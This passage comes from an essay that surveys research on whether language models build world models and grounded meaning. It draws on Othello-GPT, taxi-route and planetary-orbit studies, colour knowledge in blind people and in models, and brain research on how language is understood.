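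Jin and Rinard then tested whether the network's activations encoded the robot's state as the network wrote a program. After each instruction, they used a probe to predict the robot's position, the direction it faced and whether an obstacle blocked it. A linear probe scored 63.2% and a more powerful one 82.3%. In the second half of training, these scores rose along with the network's ability to write correct programs.

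The network might have stored only the instructions, while the probe computed their effects. To test this, Jin and Rinard gave the instructions different meanings and trained new probes to track the robot under those meanings. If the activations held only a list of instructions, the new probes should have done as well as the old ones, but they did worse.

Jin and Rinard also claim that the activations encode where the robot will be after instructions the network has not yet written, but the evidence for this is weaker. One instruction ahead, their best probe scored 79.2%, while predicting no change from the true current state would have scored 83.9%. Two instructions ahead, the probe did slightly better than this baseline, at 77.3% against 75.6%.

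Bender and Koller could reply that this isn't learning from programs alone, because the grids show what the programs do. They similarly allowed that a learner might pick up meaning from assertions in Java code. The reply is fair, but text on the web also contains many records of what people did and what happened as a result.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A network can do well on a probe and still represent its world very inaccurately. Vafa, Chen and colleagues showed this with taxi trips in Manhattan in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They turned each trip into a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions, one for each street taken. They trained the networks only on these records, not on the map itself, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street.

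Vafa and colleagues trained networks on three kinds of taxi route between intersections: the shortest, the shortest under varied traffic conditions, and random. On new trips, the networks produced a valid route 96% to 99% of the time. The one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route in 97% of cases. The networks' next turn was almost always legal, and a linear probe could usually identify the intersection the taxi had reached.

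To explain why such scores can mislead, they describe a simplified Connect-4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions because columns are so rarely full. Two different positions may allow the same moves until much later in the game, so a test that checks one move at a time will miss the difference.

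Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer sequences. If two routes lead to the same intersection and the taxis have the same destination, the possible ways onward are the same, so a network with a coherent map should allow the same next turns after either route. The "consistency" column gives the score on this test, where 1 is perfect. They also introduced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one that kept the destination reachable.

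| Trained on | Probe finds location | Consistency | Valid trips, no detours | Detour at 1% of turns | Detour at 10% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest routes, varied traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random routes | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The shortest-route training trips averaged about 40 tokens, so if 1% of turns were detours, roughly a third of trips would include at least one. About a third of that network's trips failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make it fail.

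Vafa and colleagues also drew the maps that the networks' routes implied. They kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a network's directions required one. The maps had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional slips would not explain this, because when the researchers put errors into correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

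The map shown as an illustration comes from the network trained on random routes, which completed 74% of trips even when detours replaced 75% of its turns. So a network's map can be incoherent by this measure without the network being fragile in practice.

The random-route network, too, had only verbal descriptions of trips, which complicates a popular reading of the study. 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, a Chinese article on the pursuit of general AI, attributes the failures under detours to language models having only such descriptions and no mental map. The random-route network was larger than the shortest-route network and saw more data, but the varied-traffic network was just as large and still failed. The most likely explanation for the difference is that random routes cover streets and corners that an efficient route never visits.

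Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games passed both of their tests, and it kept making legal moves after they forced it to play unexpected ones. A version that Li and colleagues had trained on about 110,000 championship games failed both tests. The most impressive evidence for a world model therefore comes from a network whose training data covered a small domain unusually well.

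### Planets without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts the paths of planets also discovers gravity. Johannes Kepler could predict planetary positions by treating orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also accounts for much else. In proportion to the two masses and the distance *r* between them, the force is

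*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Researchers trained a network about the size of the smallest GPT-2 on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet, giving it 1% of the correct forces for our own solar system. It predicted the remaining forces poorly, although a network that had already learned something like Newton's law should need few examples.

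In a larger experiment, they used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the forces the network predicted. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't involve distance. When the forces came from a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

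A planet's mass barely affects its orbit, so the network may have been unable to learn the masses from positions. To allow for this, Vafa and colleagues included two correct forces from each test system in the further training. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, which do affect each other's movement, and the network still failed to recover the law.

Many things may be readable from a network's activations, but an ordinary probe can't show which of them the network will rely on when it learns something new. Their method gives some indication by training the network on a small new task and seeing how it generalises. When they tried this with Othello, another type of network often reconstructed a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one. They suggest that such networks recover only "enough of" the board to find the next move.

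Another result in the same study was more favorable to Othello networks. Vafa and colleagues trained a GPT-style network to identify which player had more discs on the board. It was right 75% of the time when trained from scratch, and 96% of the time when it had first learned to predict moves. Something it had learned about the board evidently carried over to the new task.

They also tested three large language models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet, with the force given for ten of them, and had to supply the other forces. The prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor. All three models can state Newton's law, but they failed to apply it here. The test covered only five solar systems, though, and much stronger models have come out since.

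Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the design of the orbit network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. Neighbouring bins therefore started out no more related than distant ones, and the network had to learn which were close together. Liu and colleagues found that it had only partly learned this. A linear probe for the coordinates reached an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network that can't represent distances accurately is unlikely to represent a force that depends on them.

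They made three changes. They gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, added noise to the training data so that small errors would not build up, and limited its input to the most recent positions. The third change reflects Newton's laws, under which a planet's next position, over a short enough interval, depends only on its last two. With the first two changes and a long history as input, the network fitted ellipses, as Kepler had. With a short history, they report, it represented forces.

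Liu and colleagues agree that the original network had not found Newton's law, but they show that the failure isn't inherent in training by prediction. However, they already knew the law when they chose how much history to hide. A scientist looking for an unknown law would not know which restriction to impose.

### What this does to long timelines

These results refute the premise that training on text prediction can produce only statistics about words. One clear counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something can't happen, and Othello-GPT is one. It learned from move lists alone, and when its internal board is edited, its moves change to match, even if the edited board could never occur in a real game. *AI and World Models* (Worden, 2026) quotes Marcus's own definition of world models as "persistent, stable, updatable (and ideally up-to-date) internal representations" of the things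 in some part of the world. Othello-GPT arguably meets even that definition for the 64 squares of its board.

The counterexample doesn't show that large language models represent most of what they write about. The evidence from Llama 2 concerns places and dates, and most of it shows only that the information is present in the model. The counterexample also doesn't settle whether form can yield meaning, since Bender and Koller could say that an internal board is just more form.

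It is still reasonable to claim that models trained this way often have a patchy picture of the world, which works in familiar conditions and fails in new ones. The taxi and orbit studies support this weaker premise well for small networks. It matters for general AI because people expect a driver to cope with a closed street and an employee to cope with similar disruptions at work.

Worden takes the premise further, arguing that nobody can have a usable theory of a large neural network, so we can't reliably predict from one test how it will do on the next. He wants AI systems to include separate world models built with conventional software. Othello-GPT is a small exception to his first claim. Nanda and colleagues had a theory of how it represents the board and used that theory to predict what the network would do after an edit, but nobody has a comparable theory of a whole large language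 model.

The weaker premise supports a long timeline only if the gaps in models' representations will take a long time to fill, and none of these studies measures that. In the taxi study, training on more varied routes made the network far more robust without any new theory. In the orbit study, a few design changes apparently succeeded where training on 20 billion tokens had not. Both results come from networks no larger than GPT-2, and neither shows how quickly the largest models are improving at handling unfamiliar situations.

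The argument is harder to settle because "world model" is a vague term. In 蒋's article, Mitchell worries that people will use it for everything that separates present systems from general AI. If they do, no predictions will follow from the claim that machines lack a world model.

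## Colour words in people and models that cannot see

Othello-GPT could reconstruct the board from lists of moves because the board determines which moves are legal. Colour looks like a harder case. Kennington's students know red when they see it but couldn't put what they know into words, so it isn't obvious how a learner with only words could acquire that knowledge. The philosopher John Locke thought that no explanation could teach a blind person what colours are. As Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) recount in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, he argued that a blind person who had heard that marigolds are yellow might take "yellow" to be a texture.

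Psychologists can test Locke's claim with people blind since birth, who hear the same colour words as everyone else but never see a colour. They are the nearest human counterpart to a language model that learns only from text. The parallel is loose, because blind people also handle objects, talk with sighted people and have human brains. Anything they know about colour can be learned without seeing colours, but that doesn't show that a program could learn it from text.

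### The colour circle

In *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics of Color Names*, Marmor (1978) compared 16 students who had been totally blind since infancy with 16 who had lost their sight later and 16 with normal vision. Each student ranked all 36 possible pairs of nine colour names, including "gold" and "turquoise", by how similar the colours were. Marmor then used multidimensional scaling, which places items on a map so that the distances between them match people's similarity judgements as closely as possible.

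The sighted students' map was a circle, with the colours in the order of the spectrum and violet next to red. The map for the students blind from infancy was also a circle, and differed only in swapping gold with yellow and purple with violet. Ten of the blind students said they had not thought of the spectrum or a colour wheel, and their rankings produced a circle as good as that of the five who had. They said they had learned about colours from chance conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and from advice on how to dress.

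Individuals varied a lot around the group map. It accounted for 79% of the variance in the sighted students' rankings but only 44% for the students blind from infancy, and only seven of those 16 fitted their group's map reasonably well. In an earlier experiment with six blind adults, Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper found only two clusters, warm colours and cool colours. In the version they published in 1992, *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*, every totally blind participant's ranking fell outside the range of people with normal colour vision. So people can learn the colour circle from language, but many learn it only roughly.

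Shepard and Cooper's colour-blind participants produced the full colour circle when they ranked colour names, but the circle collapsed along the line from red to green when they ranked the colours themselves. They had apparently learned from other people how far apart red and green are, though they saw little difference themselves.

Blind people also learn subtler things about colour. "This red fruit is redder than the other red fruit" sounds natural, while "redder than the blue fruit" sounds odd. Bedny and Kim's *Redder reds, redder purples, but not redder blues* found that blind and sighted adults judged such sentences alike. Sighted people also tend to say that red is heavier than yellow, which hardly anyone would think to teach. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) reports that people blind from an early age show the same tendency, but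 more weakly. People seem to pick up the association through language, and seeing the colours seems to strengthen it.

### Bananas and polar bears

Kim, Elli and Bedny at Johns Hopkins University tested whether blind people know the facts that sighted people can easily put into words, such as that elephants are grey, and miss whatever is hard to describe. They asked 20 people blind from birth and a sighted group to sort the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, skin texture and colour. They then measured how well the two groups' piles matched (1 is a perfect match) and how consistently sighted people described each feature (1 means everyone used the same words).

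| Feature | Match between blind and sighted groups | Consistency of sighted people's descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Contrary to the expectation, the groups agreed least on colour, the easiest feature to describe. Sighted participants put polar bears, sheep and swans together as white animals. Blind participants formed no such groups, and their colour piles, unlike the sighted group's, followed biological relatedness to some extent. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. Anyone who knows that a robin is a bird can work out its rough shape and texture, because birds have wings and feathers, but can't work out its colour that way.

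In a later study from the same laboratory, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) examined how people understand why things have the colours they do. They asked 20 blind and 19 sighted people for the common colours of familiar objects. Half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, compared with nearly all the sighted ones, as Barratt (2021) describes in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to share a colour and two books not to.

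Participants also imagined exploring a remote island with unfamiliar objects, such as a green gem called an "Enly" and a yellow device for spraying chemicals. They judged how likely the next object of the same kind was to have the same colour, and the two groups again reasoned alike. Since nobody could have memorised these answers, blind participants seem to have a general theory that natural things of one kind share a colour, while manufactured things do so only when the colour has a purpose.

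A blind person's theory of colour can work well even when they are wrong about the colour of a particular thing. Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) mentions a blind participant who thought polar bears were black and explained that this helps them absorb heat and stay warm. Marina Bedny, who leads the laboratory, takes nearly the opposite view to Locke's in the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021): "Talking to people conveys in-depth understanding of color better than arbitrary color facts."

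*Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) describes a study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting these foods into groups. A conceptual role theorist would have to count this as a small difference in meaning, because "yellow" plays a smaller role in their concept of a banana. A theorist of reference would see no difference, because blind speakers defer to the rest of the community about which things are yellow, as Putnam's speaker defers to others about which trees are beeches.

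Marmor says that blind people clearly lack the ability to match colour words to colours by sight. If one of her students suddenly gained sight, the student would have no way of knowing which things in view were red.

### Where text keeps its colour knowledge

If conversation teaches people about colour, the information must be somewhere in the language. Van Paridon and Lupyan, in *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence*, tried to find it. They used word embeddings, a simple relative of language models that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it. To see how cold "blue" is, they took the vector for "hot", subtracted the vector for "cold", and measured the angle between the result and the vector for "blue":

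hotness of blue = cos(**hot** − **cold**, **blue**)

Embeddings trained on fiction were used to place nine colours on 17 scales, including cold to hot and unripe to ripe. On the cold-to-hot scale, for example, a low value places blue towards the cold end. These values predicted the ratings of both sighted and blind people, with modest effect sizes of 0.40 and 0.33 respectively.

Van Paridon and Lupyan then deleted sentences and retrained the embeddings. Removing every sentence containing both a colour word and a scale word, such as one about lips blue with cold, made almost no difference to the predictions. That is weak evidence by itself, because these sentences were only 1% of the text. Van Paridon and Lupyan also asked people what connects each colour with each adjective, and removed sentences containing the answers, such as "ice" for blue and cold. This removed 31% of the text and weakened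 the predictions substantially. Removing sentences with the nearest neighbours of the colour and scale words weakened the predictions less, even though it removed 80% of the text, so the loss of text can't be the main reason they weakened.

The association between blue and cold comes mostly from sentences about ice and the sea, few of which mention both. So a learner can pick up the association without anyone stating it.

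The colours of particular objects are harder to learn from text, because writers seldom mention what every reader can see. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik et al., 2021) compared people's judgements of the colours of 521 common objects with the predictions of language models. The models' predictions were closer to how often each colour occurred with an object in text than to the colours people reported. Models that had also trained on images did better. A text-only model and a blind person can therefore be wrong about the same facts for much the same reason.

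### Comparing colour words with colours

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, asked whether language models arrange colour words as people arrange colours. They used 330 colour samples that 51 Americans had named, and located each sample in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. The position of "purple", for example, is the average position of the samples that people called "purple".

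They took each word's other position from the models' activations, putting every colour word into the same sentences, such as "the skirt is purple" and "the purple skirt is there", to keep the context equal. They then ranked every pair of 18 common colour words by similarity, once using the models' vectors and once using CIELAB, and compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. They also trained a linear mapping from the models' vectors to CIELAB. Its score is the share of variance it explained minus the share it explained after they had shuffled the colours.

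| Source of the word vectors | Similarity ranking (τ) | Linear mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of words within three places | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| fastText (one fixed vector per word) | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| BERT, best layer | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| ELECTRA, best layer | 0.23 | 0.78 |

The mapping scores are weaker evidence than they seem. People had used the same 18 words to describe the samples the mapping learned from and the samples it predicted. The mapping could therefore learn from the examples where each word belongs, much as a probe for latitude might learn where the countries are. Even arbitrary vectors might do fairly well on this test.

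The ranking is the better measure, and it shows a real but weak match. A τ of 0.24 means that the model's ranking matches CIELAB's on which of two pairs of colours is more similar about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. BERT scored barely higher than the much simpler fastText, although a third language model, RoBERTa, reached 0.33 when given single words without a sentence. Abdou and colleagues also found that the match came from broad groupings, such as violet with purple and pink, rather than from the order of colours within a group. Shepard and Cooper had found the same pattern in six blind adults.

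Larger models did better in this study, and later ones do much better. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of colours, pitches, loudnesses, consonants, tastes and musical timbres, all described in text. The models' ratings correlated with people's in all six, and their colour ratings reproduced the colour wheel. Marjieh and colleagues treat these correlations as a lower limit on how much perceptual information language contains.

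That experiment presented each colour as a hex code, a string of six characters that specifies a colour on a web page. The web has many such codes beside colour names, so the models had more direct evidence about colour than a blind person gets from conversation. GPT-4 also grouped the same codes into colours differently in Russian and in English. Marjieh and colleagues infer that its answers depend on the language of the question as well as the code.

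GPT-4 had also trained on images, but that didn't clearly improve its judgements of colour over those of the text-only models. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* (Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4's ratings of how strongly 71 colours go with various concepts correlated well with people's. Because the model had trained on images, this result can't show how much of its knowledge came from text.

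### Attaching the words to colours

A model may get the relations between colour words right and still, like Marmor's student, be unable to say which sample is red. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested how much help a model would need to identify colours. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 models a short list of colours, each written as three numbers for its red, green and blue components and followed by its name, then asked the models to name colours that weren't on the list.

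The smaller models mostly failed, but the largest GPT-3 model could name some colours for which it had received no example. It might have memorised the colours' numbers from web pages, so Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole colour space. Every colour then had unfamiliar numbers but kept its place relative to the others. The model still generalised, but it did much worse when they assigned the numbers at random. Only the random assignment destroyed the relations between colours, so the model was using those relations.

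A model that has learned how colours are related therefore doesn't need an example of each one. If a learner knew the exact distances between all colours, four examples that don't lie in one plane would fix the position of every other colour in a three-dimensional space. Text gives only rough distances, so a real learner needs more examples, but far fewer than if it started from nothing. Each colour's position is three numbers, which is also what a digital camera records for each point of an image, though sceptics can object that three numbers aren't a perception of red.

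### Beyond colour

Colour may be unusually easy to learn from language, because people talk about it a lot. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu et al., 2025) compared models with people on about 4,400 words. People had rated each word on many scales, and the models answered the same questions. Some scales did not directly involve the senses, such as how pleasant the thing is. Others measured how much one experiences it by sight, smell or another sense, or by moving a part of the body such as the hand or foot.

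The models matched people best on the non-sensory scales, less well on the sensory ones and worst on the motor ones. Models that had also trained on images came closer to people on scales related to vision. GPT-4 differs from the text-only GPT-3.5 in much more than image training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of images. But a general improvement would presumably have raised all the scores, so training on images probably contributed.

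Xu's results don't contradict those of Marjieh and colleagues, because someone can know which of two tastes is closer to a third and still misjudge how much taste contributes to people's idea of a wedding. The ratings describe typical human experience, so a low score shows that a model summarises that experience inaccurately. It doesn't show that the model would make mistakes about the objects. The inaccuracy matters more for a theory of meaning than for most jobs.

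### One child's recordings

If perception helps, a learner that can see should need much less language. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a network on recordings from a head-mounted camera that an Australian child wore for a few hours a week between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings included 61 hours of video, about 1% of his waking life, with 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

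The network turned each frame and each utterance into a vector. Training moved the vectors closer together if the frame and the utterance had occurred at the same time, and further apart if they had not. No labels matched words to objects. If "ball" is often said when a ball is in view, while everything else in the room changes, the word's vector should end up near the vectors for pictures of balls.

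To test the network, the researchers gave it a word and four frames from the child's recordings and had it pick the matching frame. It chose correctly 61.6% of the time across 22 words, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, got 66.7%. On pictures of single objects against a white background, which look quite different from the footage of the child's house, the network's score fell to 34.7%.

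This shows that simple learning from co-occurrence can link some words to objects with a tiny amount of data, but not that the network learned language as the child did. The words it learned were mainly names of visible things, and it could not hold a conversation, which GPT-3 could do after training on text alone.

Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2023), in *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*, tested the effect on speed more directly by training language models on different amounts of text, with and without images. Images made word learning more efficient, but almost only when there was little text, and rich information from the surrounding words sometimes cancelled the gain. This suggests that vision helps most when a learner has met about as much language as a small child has, at least with the training methods of the time.

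### How a link between word and scene forms

Vong's network was explicitly trained to match words with pictures. Ordinary language models are trained only to predict the next token, and Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, asked whether they learn to link words to a scene anyway. They used transcripts of adults talking with children that include notes on what was happening, such as "takes book from mother". They gave each word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech. At the start of training, the two tokens for "book" were therefore no more closely related than "book" and "horse".

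After training, the researchers gave the network a scene in which a child asked for a new book, followed by the words "I love this". They measured the probability that the next spoken word was "book", then replaced the book in the scene with a toy and measured it again. They repeated this for 100 nouns, each in ten contexts. As training went on, having the right object in the scene raised the probability of the spoken word more and more. At first the effect was largest for words whose scene and spoken tokens had occurred together most often in training. Later the effect kept growing while that correlation weakened, so the network had learned more than a list of frequent pairs.

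Wu and colleagues then looked for where this happens. Each layer of such a network contains several attention heads, which are copies of the attention operation, each with its own parameters. In a 12-layer network, a few heads in the middle layers, mostly around the seventh and eighth, carried information from the object in the scene to the point just before the spoken word. Wu and colleagues call these aggregate heads.

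To test whether the model relies on these heads, the researchers set their output to zero. The average penalty for predicting the word rose from 4.77 to 5.62, so the word's probability roughly halved. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads gave a penalty of 4.76. Older recurrent networks (LSTMs), which compress everything they have read into one running summary, never learned the link. They cannot go back and look up a particular object.

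The "scene" in this experiment was text, and Wu and colleagues accept that the network can therefore be seen as having tied one set of symbols to another. They repeated the work with photographs, which they turned into vectors using a vision network that had never trained on language. The same kind of head appeared. Switching off such heads raised the penalty from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off random heads raised it to 8.11. The right picture had a smaller effect than the right note, and the predictions were poor throughout. They also found similar heads in LLaVA, a full-sized model that takes images, but did not switch them off systematically.

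So next-token training can produce a working connection from a picture to a word, which goes some way towards solving Harnad's symbol grounding problem. But a model may learn little from images if it can rely on text instead. Xie and Alanwar added a visual tag identifying the task to every frame of a robot-control model's training data. The model never learned to use the tag, because the written instruction already specified the task.

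### Do vision and language models converge?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that models trained on different kinds of data come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve. They reason that a photograph of a red mug and a sentence about that mug both depend on the mug itself, so a system that predicts either kind of data well enough should end up representing the things behind it. As one example, they derived two arrangements of colours, one based on which pixel colours occur near each other in photographs and the other based on language models. Both resembled the arrangement that people perceive.

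They measured convergence with about a thousand captioned pictures. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model placed nearest, then the ten captions that a language model placed nearest to the picture's caption, and counted the overlap. Better language models had more overlap, up to about 0.16, or between one and two neighbours in ten. Chance would give about 0.01.

Huh and colleagues say they don't know whether 0.16 reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with much left to explain. They also accept that some information exists in only one medium, since a picture can't express a belief in free speech and words can't fully convey the sight of an eclipse. The test probably also favours their hypothesis, because people write captions to describe pictures.

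Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) object in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks score higher on common measures of similarity even when the networks have nothing in common. After the researchers corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The networks still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were.

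The animal study illustrates such partial convergence in people. Blind and sighted participants both separated birds from sea creatures and four-legged mammals, but only the sighted participants grouped the gorilla, bears, panda and sloth separately by shape. Xie and Alanwar cite similar evidence that language models recover the boundaries of human categories but lose finer distinctions within them. The hypothesis is plausible for coarse structure, but much less secure for the details needed to recognise a particular animal.

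### What perception adds

Learners don't need sight to understand how colours relate to each other or why things have the colours they do, because text conveys both fairly well, though seeing is quicker and more reliable. Text is a poor source for the ordinary colours of things, because writers leave them out. Learners who can see therefore end up knowing more of these colours, although text could teach the same facts if someone wrote them down.

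Picking out a red thing by sight is the clearest case in which perception is necessary, because it requires some form of visual input. Patel and Pavlick's results suggest that a model trained on enough text needs only a few examples to start doing this. The experience of seeing red may be a separate matter. *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* (2025) cites brain recordings that show a form of colour knowledge derived from language in both blind and sighted people, and a second, sensory form in sighted people. If meaning includes the sensory form, blind people lack part of the meaning of "red", yet they reason about colour so well that Bedny's group had to design careful experiments to find a difference between them and sighted people.

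A lack of vision is therefore a weak reason to forecast a long delay before general AI. Blind people are generally intelligent by any definition, so general AI can't require sight. But blind people do have touch and movement, and the models in Xu's study did worst on the motor features of words. None of these experiments shows how much practice at moving things a model would need to close that gap, or whether closing it would improve anything besides physical work.

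## A theory from brain science: understanding as passing language on to other systems

Blind people reason well about colour, so understanding a colour word doesn't seem to require having seen the colour. But it may still require parts of the brain outside the language system. In *What does it mean to understand language?*, the cognitive neuroscientists Casto, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) propose that people understand a text deeply only when the brain passes its content from the language system to systems that model minds, objects and places, or that perceive and act. They call this exportation.

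The language system is a set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, on the left side in most people. On this theory, it recognises words and constructions, works out how they relate, and combines them into a representation that stays much the same if someone rephrases or translates the sentence. This is shallow understanding, which draws only on knowledge of how people use words. Deep understanding means building a rich mental model of what the words describe, which may include memories and what things look and feel like. Situation model theorists have long said something similar. The new proposal adds a claim about where in the brain understanding happens, which researchers can test with brain scans.

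A listener with only a shallow understanding of "The red mug is leaking" knows that the mug is what leaks and that "the crimson cup is dripping" means roughly the same. She may also know that leaks make things wet, since people often say so. But she would need the brain areas that model physical objects to work out that the puddle will reach the laptop, and those that model minds to guess that the speaker wants her to pick up the mug. The line between shallow and deep understanding is uncertain because, as Casto and colleagues admit, nobody agrees on which meanings word patterns can capture.

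Export may not always happen. The language system handles only about a sentence at a time, so export should be more likely for longer passages. It should also be more likely when people are interested in what they hear or read. Someone hearing a doctor describe treatments for a disease probably exports much more after being diagnosed with that disease than before. Casto and colleagues leave open whether export usually happens in everyday reading.

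### What the language system does by itself

To find a person's language areas, researchers scan her brain while she reads sentences and strings of made-up words, and pick out the areas that respond more to the sentences. They can then test what else those areas respond to. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) reviews such work and reports that the areas respond when people read, hear or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument, read computer code or think about what someone else believes.

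Kauf, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic inputs must be syntactically parsable to fully engage the language network*, tested whether the response of these areas depends on a sentence making sense. They showed 21 people twelve-word sentences, one word at a time. To make nonsense versions, they replaced each noun, verb, adjective and adverb with one of the same grammatical type from another sentence in the set, so both versions drew on the same words. The language areas responded about as strongly to the nonsense as to the ordinary sentences. They responded much less to sentences with the words in reverse order, although words that belong together were still close together. So the response depends on whether the reader can build a grammatical structure, and Kauf and colleagues conclude that other parts of the brain judge plausibility.

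The experiment doesn't quite establish that the language system's understanding is so seriously limited. Two sentences can produce the same amount of activity even when that activity carries different information. The readers also had no reason to care whether the sentences made sense, since their only task was to say whether a test word matched the last word they had seen.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* (Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues, 2021), people looked at line drawings, such as a cop arresting a criminal or a criminal arresting a cop, and had to judge whether the scene was plausible. Their language areas were more active than when they only had to say which way the drawing was moving. This seems to be evidence against a strict separation, since the drawings contained no words.

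Ivanova and colleagues therefore gave the drawings to two men, S.A. and P.R., who had lost most of their left-hemisphere language areas and had severe difficulty with language (global aphasia). In a second task, the men saw each drawing again with a sentence underneath and had to decide whether the two matched. Guessing would score 50% on either task.

| Task | Healthy people of similar age | S.A. | P.R. |
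|---|---|---|---|
| Is the scene plausible? | 95.7% | 91.0% | 84.6% |
| Does the sentence match the scene? | 98.3% | 60.8% | 46.4% |

So people can work out who is doing what to whom, and whether the event is normal, without a working language network. Together, the two experiments also show that a brain area can be active during a task that doesn't require it. Mahowald and colleagues add the reverse case: people with semantic dementia can still speak but no longer know that pumpkins are usually orange, even when tested with pictures.

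*Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* reports less encouraging results from a larger group of patients. In one task, patients had to work out the rule for sorting cards. Seventy per cent managed at least two of the six categories, but nobody with a severe loss of comprehension did. Many patients who had mainly lost grammar did well. S.A. and P.R. fit this pattern, because each could still match at least 60 of 66 single words to pictures. Their cases are good evidence that thought survives the loss of grammar, but weaker evidence that it survives the loss of word meanings. The card-sorting result doesn't show that reasoning depends on language, since an injury that destroys comprehension may also damage neighbouring brain areas.

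Both men had also used language normally into middle age. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that separate mechanisms in an adult don't imply that language and thought developed separately. Mahowald and colleagues accept part of this, noting that children who get access to language late also learn late to reason about other people.

### What would count as export

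The claim that other systems take over where the language system reaches its limits needs its own evidence, and Casto and colleagues set three standards for it. First, the other region should have a specific function, because activity in a region that responds to many things could reflect any of them. Second, researchers should locate the region separately in each person, since its position varies and averaging across brains blurs it with its neighbours. Third, language should raise the region's activity above its resting level, preferably about as much as the region's usual stimuli do. A region doesn't meet this third standard if its activity falls below rest for stories about both places and people, even if it falls less for places.

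The best example is a brain network for thinking about other minds. It responds strongly when people read a passage that requires them to infer what a character believes, but not when the passage requires a similar inference about a physical representation, such as an out-of-date photograph. It responds even if nobody asks the readers a question, and also when people watch silent films about people's thoughts.

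The evidence for other brain areas is thinner. Areas that handle intuitive physics respond more to written problems about objects than to problems about people, but the participants were solving problems rather than just reading. Casto and colleagues have preliminary results for areas that process scenes and some specific predictions about them, such as that one area should respond to a description of an open doorway. Nobody knows whether the area that recognises faces responds when someone reads a novelist's description of a face.

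Supporters of embodied language have made the much stronger claim that understanding routinely re-runs perception and movement. In 2004 Olaf Hauk and colleagues reported that reading "lick", "pick" and "kick" activated parts of the motor cortex at or next to those that move the mouth, arm and leg. "Next to" is a problem because many such studies averaged across brains. Casto and colleagues also cite a study in which people understood descriptions of motion without activating the areas used to see motion.

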